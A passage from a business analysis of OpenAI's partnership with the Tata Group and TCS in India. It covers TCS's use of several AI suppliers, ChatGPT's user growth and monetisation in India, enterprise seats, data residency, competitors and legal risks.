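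Some clients also face legal or political limits on where their data goes. European governments and regulated companies increasingly want data residency, keeping data in a given country or region, and many would prefer a supplier outside American control. TCS can offer these clients Mistral's models. It earned almost a third of its revenue in the June quarter from Britain and continental Europe.

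Relying on one AI company would also be risky. That company could raise its prices, withdraw a model that TCS's products depend on, or start selling the same services as TCS. Investors worry about this competition. After Anthropic released tools for legal teams in February, shares in TCS, Infosys and other Indian IT companies fell by as much as 6% within two days, according to Outlook Business. By 8 October, TCS's shares had fallen about 36% since the start of the year, according to IANS, though weak demand and price cuts presumably contributed. Working with several AI companies gives TCS alternatives if one of them becomes a competitor, but it would not help much if they all did.

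### What OpenAI can gain without exclusivity

OpenAI loses less from this arrangement than it might seem. TCS pays for each ChatGPT seat whether or not it also pays for Claude. OpenAI still earns usage fees even if a client's system sends only its difficult questions to an OpenAI model. If a client has already decided to buy ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI just needs TCS to be able to install it, and TCS can do that while also working with OpenAI's competitors.

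Exclusivity would have had drawbacks for OpenAI too. TCS would have wanted compensation for giving up clients who prefer other models, probably lower prices or guaranteed business. OpenAI might also have had to stop working with Accenture, Infosys and its other integrators, which together reach far more companies than TCS.

OpenAI is the only one of the five companies with an announced plan to rent data centre capacity from HyperVault. This gives TCS a stake in OpenAI's growth, because OpenAI is more likely to take up its option on more space if it does well. But OpenAI has committed to its first 100 megawatts whether or not TCS recommends ChatGPT to clients, so the data centre deal gives TCS's salespeople only a weak incentive to recommend it.

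Because the partnership isn't exclusive, OpenAI has to compete for each project. TCS's engineers can try Codex and Claude Code on similar work and see which does better. These comparisons help OpenAI when its models are ahead and hurt it when they are behind, and the lead has changed often.

### Which tools TCS staff use

Less favourably for OpenAI, having so many overlapping tools may reduce the use of each. An employee with ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude will probably settle on one or two. TCS also has to maintain security rules, permissions and training for every product, which gives managers a reason to choose a default. That default could easily be Copilot, because it arrived earlier and works inside software that employees already have open. OpenAI also wants TCS to standardise software development with Codex, which looks harder if some teams prefer Claude Code or GitHub Copilot.

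The only published usage figure for TCS partly supports this reading. Microsoft reported that 86% of TCS employees with a Copilot licence "actively use AI in their daily work". That would be about 86,000 people, or one in seven TCS employees. Microsoft, which sells Copilot, did not define active use, and its wording refers to AI in general, so the figure could include people who mainly use another tool.

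Copilot can also have high adoption and still take up little of the working day. At Wipro, more than 95% of Copilot users were active each month, but they averaged 23 actions a week, or about five per working day. If TCS's employees are similar, they have plenty of time left for other tools. The products also suit different tasks. A project manager might summarise meetings in Copilot, while an engineer on the same team spends most of the day in Codex.

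Cost is unlikely to force TCS to choose between Copilot, Claude and ChatGPT. Microsoft introduced Copilot at $30 per user a month, so 100,000 licences would cost $36 million a year without a discount. If Claude and ChatGPT cost $20 per user a month each, 50,000 Claude seats would add $12 million and 200,000 ChatGPT seats $48 million. The total of $96 million is about 0.3% of TCS's annual revenue.

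Neither TCS nor its suppliers have published usage figures for Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT or Codex at TCS, so which tool its engineers prefer is unknown. Copilot appears to be the most widely used of the five suppliers' products for general office work. But almost half a million TCS employees had no Copilot licence in June, and OpenAI could reach its "hundreds of thousands" from that group alone. Many of those employees may have less use for an assistant, since TCS presumably gave the first licences to the people who would benefit most.

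## How the terms serve OpenAI's growth in India

India was already one of ChatGPT's largest markets when OpenAI and Tata announced their partnership. OpenAI counted more than 100 million weekly users there in February 2026. *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that Sam Altman ranked India second to the United States at the time. By November India ranked first, according to *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users* (EconoTimes, 2026). The executive, Prabhjeet Singh, OpenAI's managing director for India, said the number of users had doubled since January but gave no new total.

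If the January number was close to 100 million and has since doubled, a rough guess is that India now has around 200 million weekly users, a sixth of the 1.2 billion OpenAI reports worldwide. Business Standard's *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (2026) reports that Raji, who runs the technology behind OpenAI's applications, said in October that India had twice as many users as a year earlier. If both comparisons are exact, the number hardly changed between October 2025 and January 2026, when OpenAI was giving away a paid plan, so one of them is probably imprecise.

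ChatGPT was already popular in India without Tata's help, but OpenAI needs more of its users there to pay, or companies to pay for them. The Tata terms could help if Tata buys seats, if its example persuades other companies, if TCS brings in its clients, or if people who train on OpenAI's products later prefer them at work.

### Why many users bring in little money

OpenAI does not publish its Indian revenue or how many Indians pay for ChatGPT. The nearest substitute is the analytics company Sensor Tower's estimate of purchases in the mobile app. Indian users spent $8 million on subscriptions this way from 2023 until some time in 2025, compared with $330 million in the United States, according to BusinessGhana's *ChatGPT adoption skyrockets in India but monetization may be trailing*. The estimate leaves out subscriptions bought on the website, but that alone cannot explain a 40-fold gap.

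Price was one obvious reason. At the time, the cheapest paid plan in India cost $20 a month. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Go there at ₹399 a month, a little over $4. It then gave a free year of Go to Indian users who signed up from 4 November 2025.

The giveaway immediately cost OpenAI income. ChatGPT's revenue in India fell by 33% in November and 32% in December, according to The Hans India's *India Emerges as Global Leader in AI App Downloads*. If each figure compares with the month before, revenue more than halved in two months. ChatGPT still took more than 60% of what Indians spent inside generative AI apps.

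OpenAI's head of global affairs, Christopher Lehane, defended the offer in Business Today's *Davos WEF 2026* (2026) as "a signal of our long-term commitment". The first free years ended in November 2026, the same week as Singh's interview. Singh said turning active users into paying subscribers was a challenge for OpenAI. The renewals will be the first large test of whether Indians who are used to Go will pay for it.

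People aged 18 to 24 send just under half of all ChatGPT messages in India, compared with about a third worldwide, according to OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026). Only about 35% of Indian messages concern work, though this is slightly above the global 30%. These figures exclude company accounts. A student preparing for an exam may use ChatGPT every day but be unable to afford a ₹399 monthly subscription, and OpenAI still has to pay for the computing behind each answer.

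Indians spend little on apps of all kinds, not only AI apps. They spent more than 1.2 trillion hours on mobile apps in 2025, about three times as many as the next country, yet India is not among the top 20 markets for app revenue, according to Business Standard (2026). Apps earned a little over $1 billion from in-app purchases in India that year, or about 8 cents per hundred hours of use.

Advertising lets OpenAI earn from people who will never subscribe. In August 2026 it began showing ads to adults in India on the Free and Go plans, with more than 50 brands expected in the first week, as Gupta (2026) reports in *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*. Small businesses can advertise with a daily budget of ₹725, or about $8. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT ads had reached annualised revenue of $1 billion worldwide by the end of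 that month. That is about a dollar a year for each weekly user. Ads are usually much cheaper in India than in America, but even at 50 cents a year per user, 100 million Indian users would bring in $50 million a year.

### Seats for Tata's own staff

A company seat is worth much more to OpenAI than a consumer subscription. At an assumed price of $20 a month, one ChatGPT Enterprise seat brings in $240 a year, almost as much as five Go subscribers. The employer also pays for all its seats under one contract, so OpenAI doesn't have to persuade each employee to subscribe.

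The 200,000 seats in OpenAI's version of the plan would bring in $48 million a year at that price. OpenAI would need roughly a million Go subscribers, or 1% of its Indian users in February, to earn the same amount. The 5,000 seats in Tata's version would bring in only $1.2 million a year, as much as about 24,000 Go subscribers. Tata's seats could therefore be one of OpenAI's larger sources of income in India or a very minor one.

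OpenAI also pays the Tata Group for data-centre capacity. If it pays HyperVault $80 a month per kilowatt, a plausible price for a large tenant in India, rent on the first 100 megawatts would come to $96 million a year, twice the income from 200,000 seats. OpenAI could therefore easily end up paying the Tata Group more than it receives. It needs computing capacity anyway, though, so the rent is not a cost of winning Tata as a customer.

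Growth from TCS seats is also limited. If every TCS employee had one, OpenAI could earn more from TCS only by raising the price, adding features or charging for heavier use. To keep growing in India, it would have to sell to other companies.

### A customer that persuades others

Companies buying unfamiliar software often look at what similar companies have chosen. A steelmaker in Odisha may take more notice if Tata Steel uses ChatGPT than if a payments app does. Singh said trust, security and confidence in the return on investment affect whether Indian businesses adopt AI. A large, cautious customer can help with all three, because its lawyers and security staff have already examined the product.

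OpenAI had many Indian customers before Tata, but most of the eight companies in the February post are internet businesses. Raji described how one of them, the streaming service JioHotstar, uses OpenAI's voice technology to let viewers of a cricket match ask about a particular over (a set of six balls). This is a good demonstration for other media companies, but of little use to a manufacturer or an insurer. Tata, with its steel plants, car factories and hotels, would fill that gap in the list.

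So far OpenAI can use Tata's name but has no results to show. A cautious buyer would want to know how many people at Tata use ChatGPT, what they use it for and how much time it saves. Without those answers, the February announcement shows only that Tata was willing to try the product. TCS is also an imperfect example for other companies because it earns money from installing AI and so has a reason to praise it. A Tata company that makes watches or trucks would be a more convincing example.

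Weekly users of Codex in India rose 27-fold between the start of 2026 and May, according to Outlook Business (2026), and daily interactions had risen more than 20-fold by late April. This growth might look like evidence that the example is working. India was among the top five countries for Codex adoption. More than a quarter of requests were unrelated to coding, and users also had Codex draft documents and organise research.

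OpenAI did not give the starting number, so the 27-fold rise could be from 5,000 users to 135,000 or from 20,000 to 540,000. Codex was also growing quickly in the rest of the world, and OpenAI named Infosys and the payments company Razorpay alongside TCS as Indian collaborators. Before the Tata announcement, paying ChatGPT users in India were already using Codex at about three times the global median. Most of the rise probably came from programmers and small companies who would have tried it anyway.

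Raji said in October that Codex was spreading among large Indian companies as well as startups. The only Indian results Raji mentioned came from last-mile delivery companies, and OpenAI had not yet published those case studies. Singh said businesses were moving from trials to regular use but did not say how many.

### Reaching companies through TCS

Joint selling gives OpenAI access to TCS's clients. A bank that has worked with TCS for twenty years doesn't have to vet a new contractor before it installs ChatGPT Enterprise. The OpenAI Partner Network, where TCS is in the top tier, gives TCS a reason to recommend OpenAI's products.

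However, most of these clients are outside India. The table uses TCS's published accounts for the quarter ending in June 2026, when its total revenue was $7,624 million. The dollar amounts are that total multiplied by each market's share.

| Market | Share of TCS's revenue | Revenue in the quarter | Growth in a year, at constant exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 48.3% | $3,682 million | 2.0% |
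| United Kingdom | 17.2% | $1,311 million | −0.6% |
| Continental Europe | 15.4% | $1,174 million | 4.3% |
| Asia Pacific, without India | 8.4% | $640 million | 2.5% |
| India | 6.2% | $473 million | 22.9% |
| Middle East and Africa | 2.5% | $191 million | 7.6% |
| Latin America | 2.0% | $152 million | −2.1% |

If joint sales followed the same pattern, OpenAI would earn about eight times as much through TCS in North America as in India. If one in ten of TCS's million-dollar clients bought 5,000 seats, OpenAI would earn $168 million a year, but only about $10 million of that would come from India. The joint-selling term may therefore do more for OpenAI's growth outside India than within it.

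India was TCS's fastest-growing market by a wide margin, which makes it more attractive than its size suggests. However, the 22.9% growth rate excludes the effect of exchange rates, and the rupee had weakened. In dollars, TCS's Indian revenue grew by only about 10%, from roughly $430 million to $473 million. The earlier period was also weak, because a large contract with the state-owned telecoms company BSNL had been winding down. A falling rupee also reduces OpenAI's dollar revenue from each ₹399 Go subscription.

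Sales to some of TCS's foreign clients could still increase use in India. By 2024 multinational companies had more than 1,700 offices there doing work such as accounting, engineering and customer support for the rest of the business, with about 1.9 million employees. If TCS sold ChatGPT Enterprise to an American bank, thousands of the users might work in Hyderabad. OpenAI might count those users in India even if it recorded the sale in the United States.

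Some of TCS's clients in India are more important than their share of its revenue suggests. TCS runs the technology for the government's passport service, and its BaNCS software handles accounts at State Bank of India, the country's largest bank. OpenAI would struggle to sell to such organisations without a contractor they already trust. Neither company has announced a joint sale to such a client.

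Meanwhile, OpenAI is learning to do more of this work itself. Raji said it had teams in India that help companies connect its technology to their systems, although he did not say how large the teams were. TCS would still be more useful for long and tedious work, such as cleaning up 15 years of an insurer's scanned claims so that an AI agent can read them.

### Trained workers who prefer ChatGPT

People who learn to do their job with one product may ask for it at their next employer. TCS is unusually well suited to spreading this demand because so many people leave it. Its attrition rate was 13.6% in the year to June, or about 80,000 people if that rate applies to the whole workforce. If a third of them had used ChatGPT Enterprise at TCS, around 27,000 people a year would bring experience with it to other companies, including banks, startups and TCS's competitors. If TCS has only 5,000 seats,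 the number falls to about 700.

The training terms could add to this, since a certificate marks someone as competent with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI also reaches future workers while they are still students. India has more students using ChatGPT than any other country, OpenAI's Raghav Gupta told Dhruvaraj. Gupta mentioned millions of students, far more than the partnership's courses are likely to reach soon. Many students have therefore already gained, mostly for free, the familiarity OpenAI would want from a training programme.

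It is less clear whether familiarity leads to sales. Employees seldom choose their company's software, and the person who does may care more about price, security or a discount from Microsoft. Someone who has learned to give ChatGPT clear instructions and check its answers can also learn to do the same in Claude or Gemini within an afternoon. Raghav Gupta himself expects prompt writing to become "a baseline skill" by 2030 and thinks judgement, which does little to tie anyone to one supplier, will matter more.

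Programmers may be a partial exception. A team that has written instruction files, tests and review rules around Codex would need to do some work before switching, and programmers have more say than most employees in which tools they use. If training in India does produce loyal customers for OpenAI, they will probably appear first among software engineers in Telangana and Karnataka, the states where OpenAI found the heaviest use of its coding features.

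### Data residency

Some Indian customers cannot buy ChatGPT Enterprise unless OpenAI keeps their data in India, even if their staff already know the product well. This requirement, called data residency, can mean storing a customer's files and conversations in India while sending each question to a model running elsewhere. It can also mean running the model in India as well, so that questions never leave the country. A bank's lawyers may accept local storage alone for marketing texts but insist that the model also run in India for loan files.

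OpenAI has let business customers in India store their data there since May 2025. The Tata partnership is meant to let OpenAI process data in India too. OpenAI wrote that HyperVault's capacity would let its most advanced models run in India and meet the requirements of "mission-critical and government workloads". Running the models nearby should also shorten the delay before an answer begins, which users notice most in voice conversations.

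Several Indian rules limit where companies can store and process data. Since 2018 the central bank has required payment companies to store full transaction data only in India. The securities regulator requires the firms it supervises to keep and process their data in the country when they use cloud services. India's 2023 data protection law is looser and generally lets companies send personal data abroad unless the government restricts the destination. But it also lets the government require the largest data handlers to keep certain kinds of data in India, so a cautious company might choose to process its data there before it has to.

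Government offices may set stricter rules than the law requires. In January 2025 India's finance ministry told its staff not to use ChatGPT or the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on office devices, because of the risk to confidential documents. A version that runs in an Indian data centre under a contract with TCS would address only part of that concern, since American law can require an American company to hand over data it holds abroad.

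OpenAI has other ways to offer local processing. 杨 reports that customers can use its models through Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models, and have their requests processed in India. This option was available by November 2026, when HyperVault's capacity for OpenAI was still only planned. OpenAI also offers "zero data retention" to companies that build its models into their own software, which means it does not keep their requests after answering them. That may be enough for a company that worries mainly about stored copies.

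HyperVault would matter more if demand grew, because OpenAI will control how it uses the space it rents there, while Amazon decides how much capacity to give OpenAI's models in India and at what price. A ministry might also be more comfortable with a building owned largely by an Indian company. For now, data residency is the term most clearly connected to a type of customer OpenAI could not easily serve before, but OpenAI can now also provide it without Tata.

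### Shopping and payments

The closest thing to a consumer term between OpenAI and Tata predates the partnership. In October 2025, OpenAI, Razorpay and the organisation that runs India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) started a pilot that let people shop and pay inside ChatGPT. UPI lets Indians pay instantly from their bank accounts by phone. BigBasket, a large Tata-owned online grocer, was one of the first two businesses in the pilot.

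In principle, someone could ask ChatGPT for a dinner recipe for six and have BigBasket deliver the ingredients. OpenAI could charge a commission on the order or sell advertising around it, and so earn money even from users who never subscribe. Tata would gain another way to sell groceries, and later perhaps hotel rooms or flights. But neither February announcement mentions the pilot, and BigBasket didn't need a group-wide agreement to join it.

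OpenAI has since introduced a more general payment service, described in its *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), which lets agents pay for purchases the user approves. At its launch in November, it was open only to subscribers of the expensive Pro plan in the United States. It relies on card networks, while UPI dominates everyday digital payments in India. Singh told The Economic Times that news about UPI would follow within weeks, but did not mention Tata. If OpenAI connects ChatGPT to UPI across the country, Tata's shops will probably be a few among thousands.

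### Competition for Indian users and companies

OpenAI's competitors are also giving away expensive products in India. Google offered its AI Pro subscription free to customers of Jio, the country's largest mobile operator. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, offered its Pro plan free to customers of Jio's rival Airtel. These companies hope to win the most users first and earn money from them later, according to Outlook Business' *AI Giants' India Push*.

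Tata can't offer OpenAI a similar channel, because it gave up its consumer mobile business to Airtel in 2019. OpenAI has done well without one. Vengattil's *Sensor Tower*, a Reuters report on that company's estimates, gives ChatGPT 73 million daily users in India against 17 million for Google's Gemini. The report appeared while the free offers were new, so the gap may have changed. Google makes Android, the software on most Indian phones, so it can put Gemini in front of people who have never looked for a chatbot.

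Anthropic competes more directly for the customers Tata could help OpenAI reach. It opened an office in Bengaluru in February 2026, and its agreement with TCS covers 50,000 Claude licences. TCS may therefore present both Claude and Codex to an Indian company that hires it for an AI project.

OpenAI faces a different kind of competition from Indian models. The best known come from Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company the government chose in 2025 to build a national language model. Its models handle many Indian languages, and a ministry can run them on its own computers without sending data to an American company. They are much weaker than OpenAI's best models at difficult work such as programming. But a state government that wants to answer farmers' questions about subsidies in Marathi may not need the strongest model, and will care a lot about cost and control.

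OpenAI is responding mainly by changing its product. Raji said the company was considering a distinct version for India, designed more around voice, Android phones and unreliable internet connections. OpenAI has added Hindi voices and is improving how its models handle conversations that switch between Hindi and English. Singh also said Hindi and regional languages were the main focus for reaching the next group of users. TCS might help with testing or data, but none of this work depends on the partnership.

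### Legal risks

OpenAI's legal position in India could affect its costs and its customers' willingness to buy. The Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024, alleging that it had trained its models on ANI's articles without permission. OpenAI denied infringing copyright. A cautious customer might ask what would happen to its systems if a court restricted the model they run on, and might want OpenAI to cover any losses.

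OpenAI also argued that Indian courts had no jurisdiction, partly because it had no office in India and kept its servers abroad. Opening offices and renting data centre space in India makes the company more acceptable to ministries and banks there, but it also weakens that argument and makes the company easier to sue. OpenAI could still say that it trained its models elsewhere.

In December 2025 a government committee proposed letting AI companies train on published works in return for compulsory royalties. That would remove some uncertainty and add a cost. Since the royalties would apply to OpenAI's competitors too, they would hurt its margins more than its market share.

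The data protection law is the more immediate concern for companies buying ChatGPT Enterprise. Its main duties take effect in May 2027, with penalties of up to ₹250 crore (more than $25 million) for failing to protect personal data. An insurer that gives customer records to OpenAI remains responsible for them, so it will want strict contract terms and may delay a purchase until it gets them. TCS could help because it can set up a client's permissions and deletion rules and has handled sensitive data for Indian banks for decades.

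### What OpenAI could have done without Tata

OpenAI's consumer growth in India would probably have been about the same without the Tata partnership. The cheap plan and the free year came before it, and the ads and Hindi voices don't involve Tata. ChatGPT has 100 million weekly users in India, so even if, say, 300,000 TCS employees were all new to it, they would add only 0.3%.

The same is true of OpenAI's local organisation. In February it had an office in New Delhi and planned to open two more during the year, in Mumbai and Bengaluru. By October it had offices in all three cities, Raji said. The new locations make sense with or without Tata, since Mumbai is India's financial centre and Bengaluru has one of its largest concentrations of programmers. In June OpenAI hired Singh, the outgoing president of Uber's Indian business, as its first managing director for the country (Constantin, 2026,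 *OpenAI hires Uber India's chief as its first managing director*). Singh has experience selling a low-priced service to very large numbers of Indians, which is more relevant to OpenAI's main problem there than anything in the Tata agreement.

OpenAI had alternatives to TCS for company sales. HCLTech was already a partner, and Infosys joined two months after Tata. Both could install ChatGPT Enterprise at an Indian bank, but they would have had a harder time at the banks and government departments where TCS runs the core systems. A bank is unlikely to let a new contractor connect an AI agent to account records that TCS already maintains.

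OpenAI could probably also have secured joint selling and some TCS seats through an ordinary sales partnership with TCS, without the Tata Group or HyperVault. TCS agreed to sell with Anthropic and Mistral, and neither announced any plan to rent TCS's data centres. The wider deal may have brought OpenAI more attention from TCS's senior managers, and Chandrasekaran's support could help with other Tata companies, but both benefits are hard to value.

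The large block of capacity would have been the hardest part of the deal to replace quickly. OpenAI could have turned to Reliance or the Adani Group, which are also building very large data centres in India, but both have data centre partnerships with Google, and Reliance owns Jio, which distributes Gemini. Tata had land, money and no comparable commitment to one of OpenAI's main competitors when it signed with OpenAI. If OpenAI later wins ministries and banks that insist on local processing, Tata will have helped it earn some of that income, even if TCS never sells them any seats.
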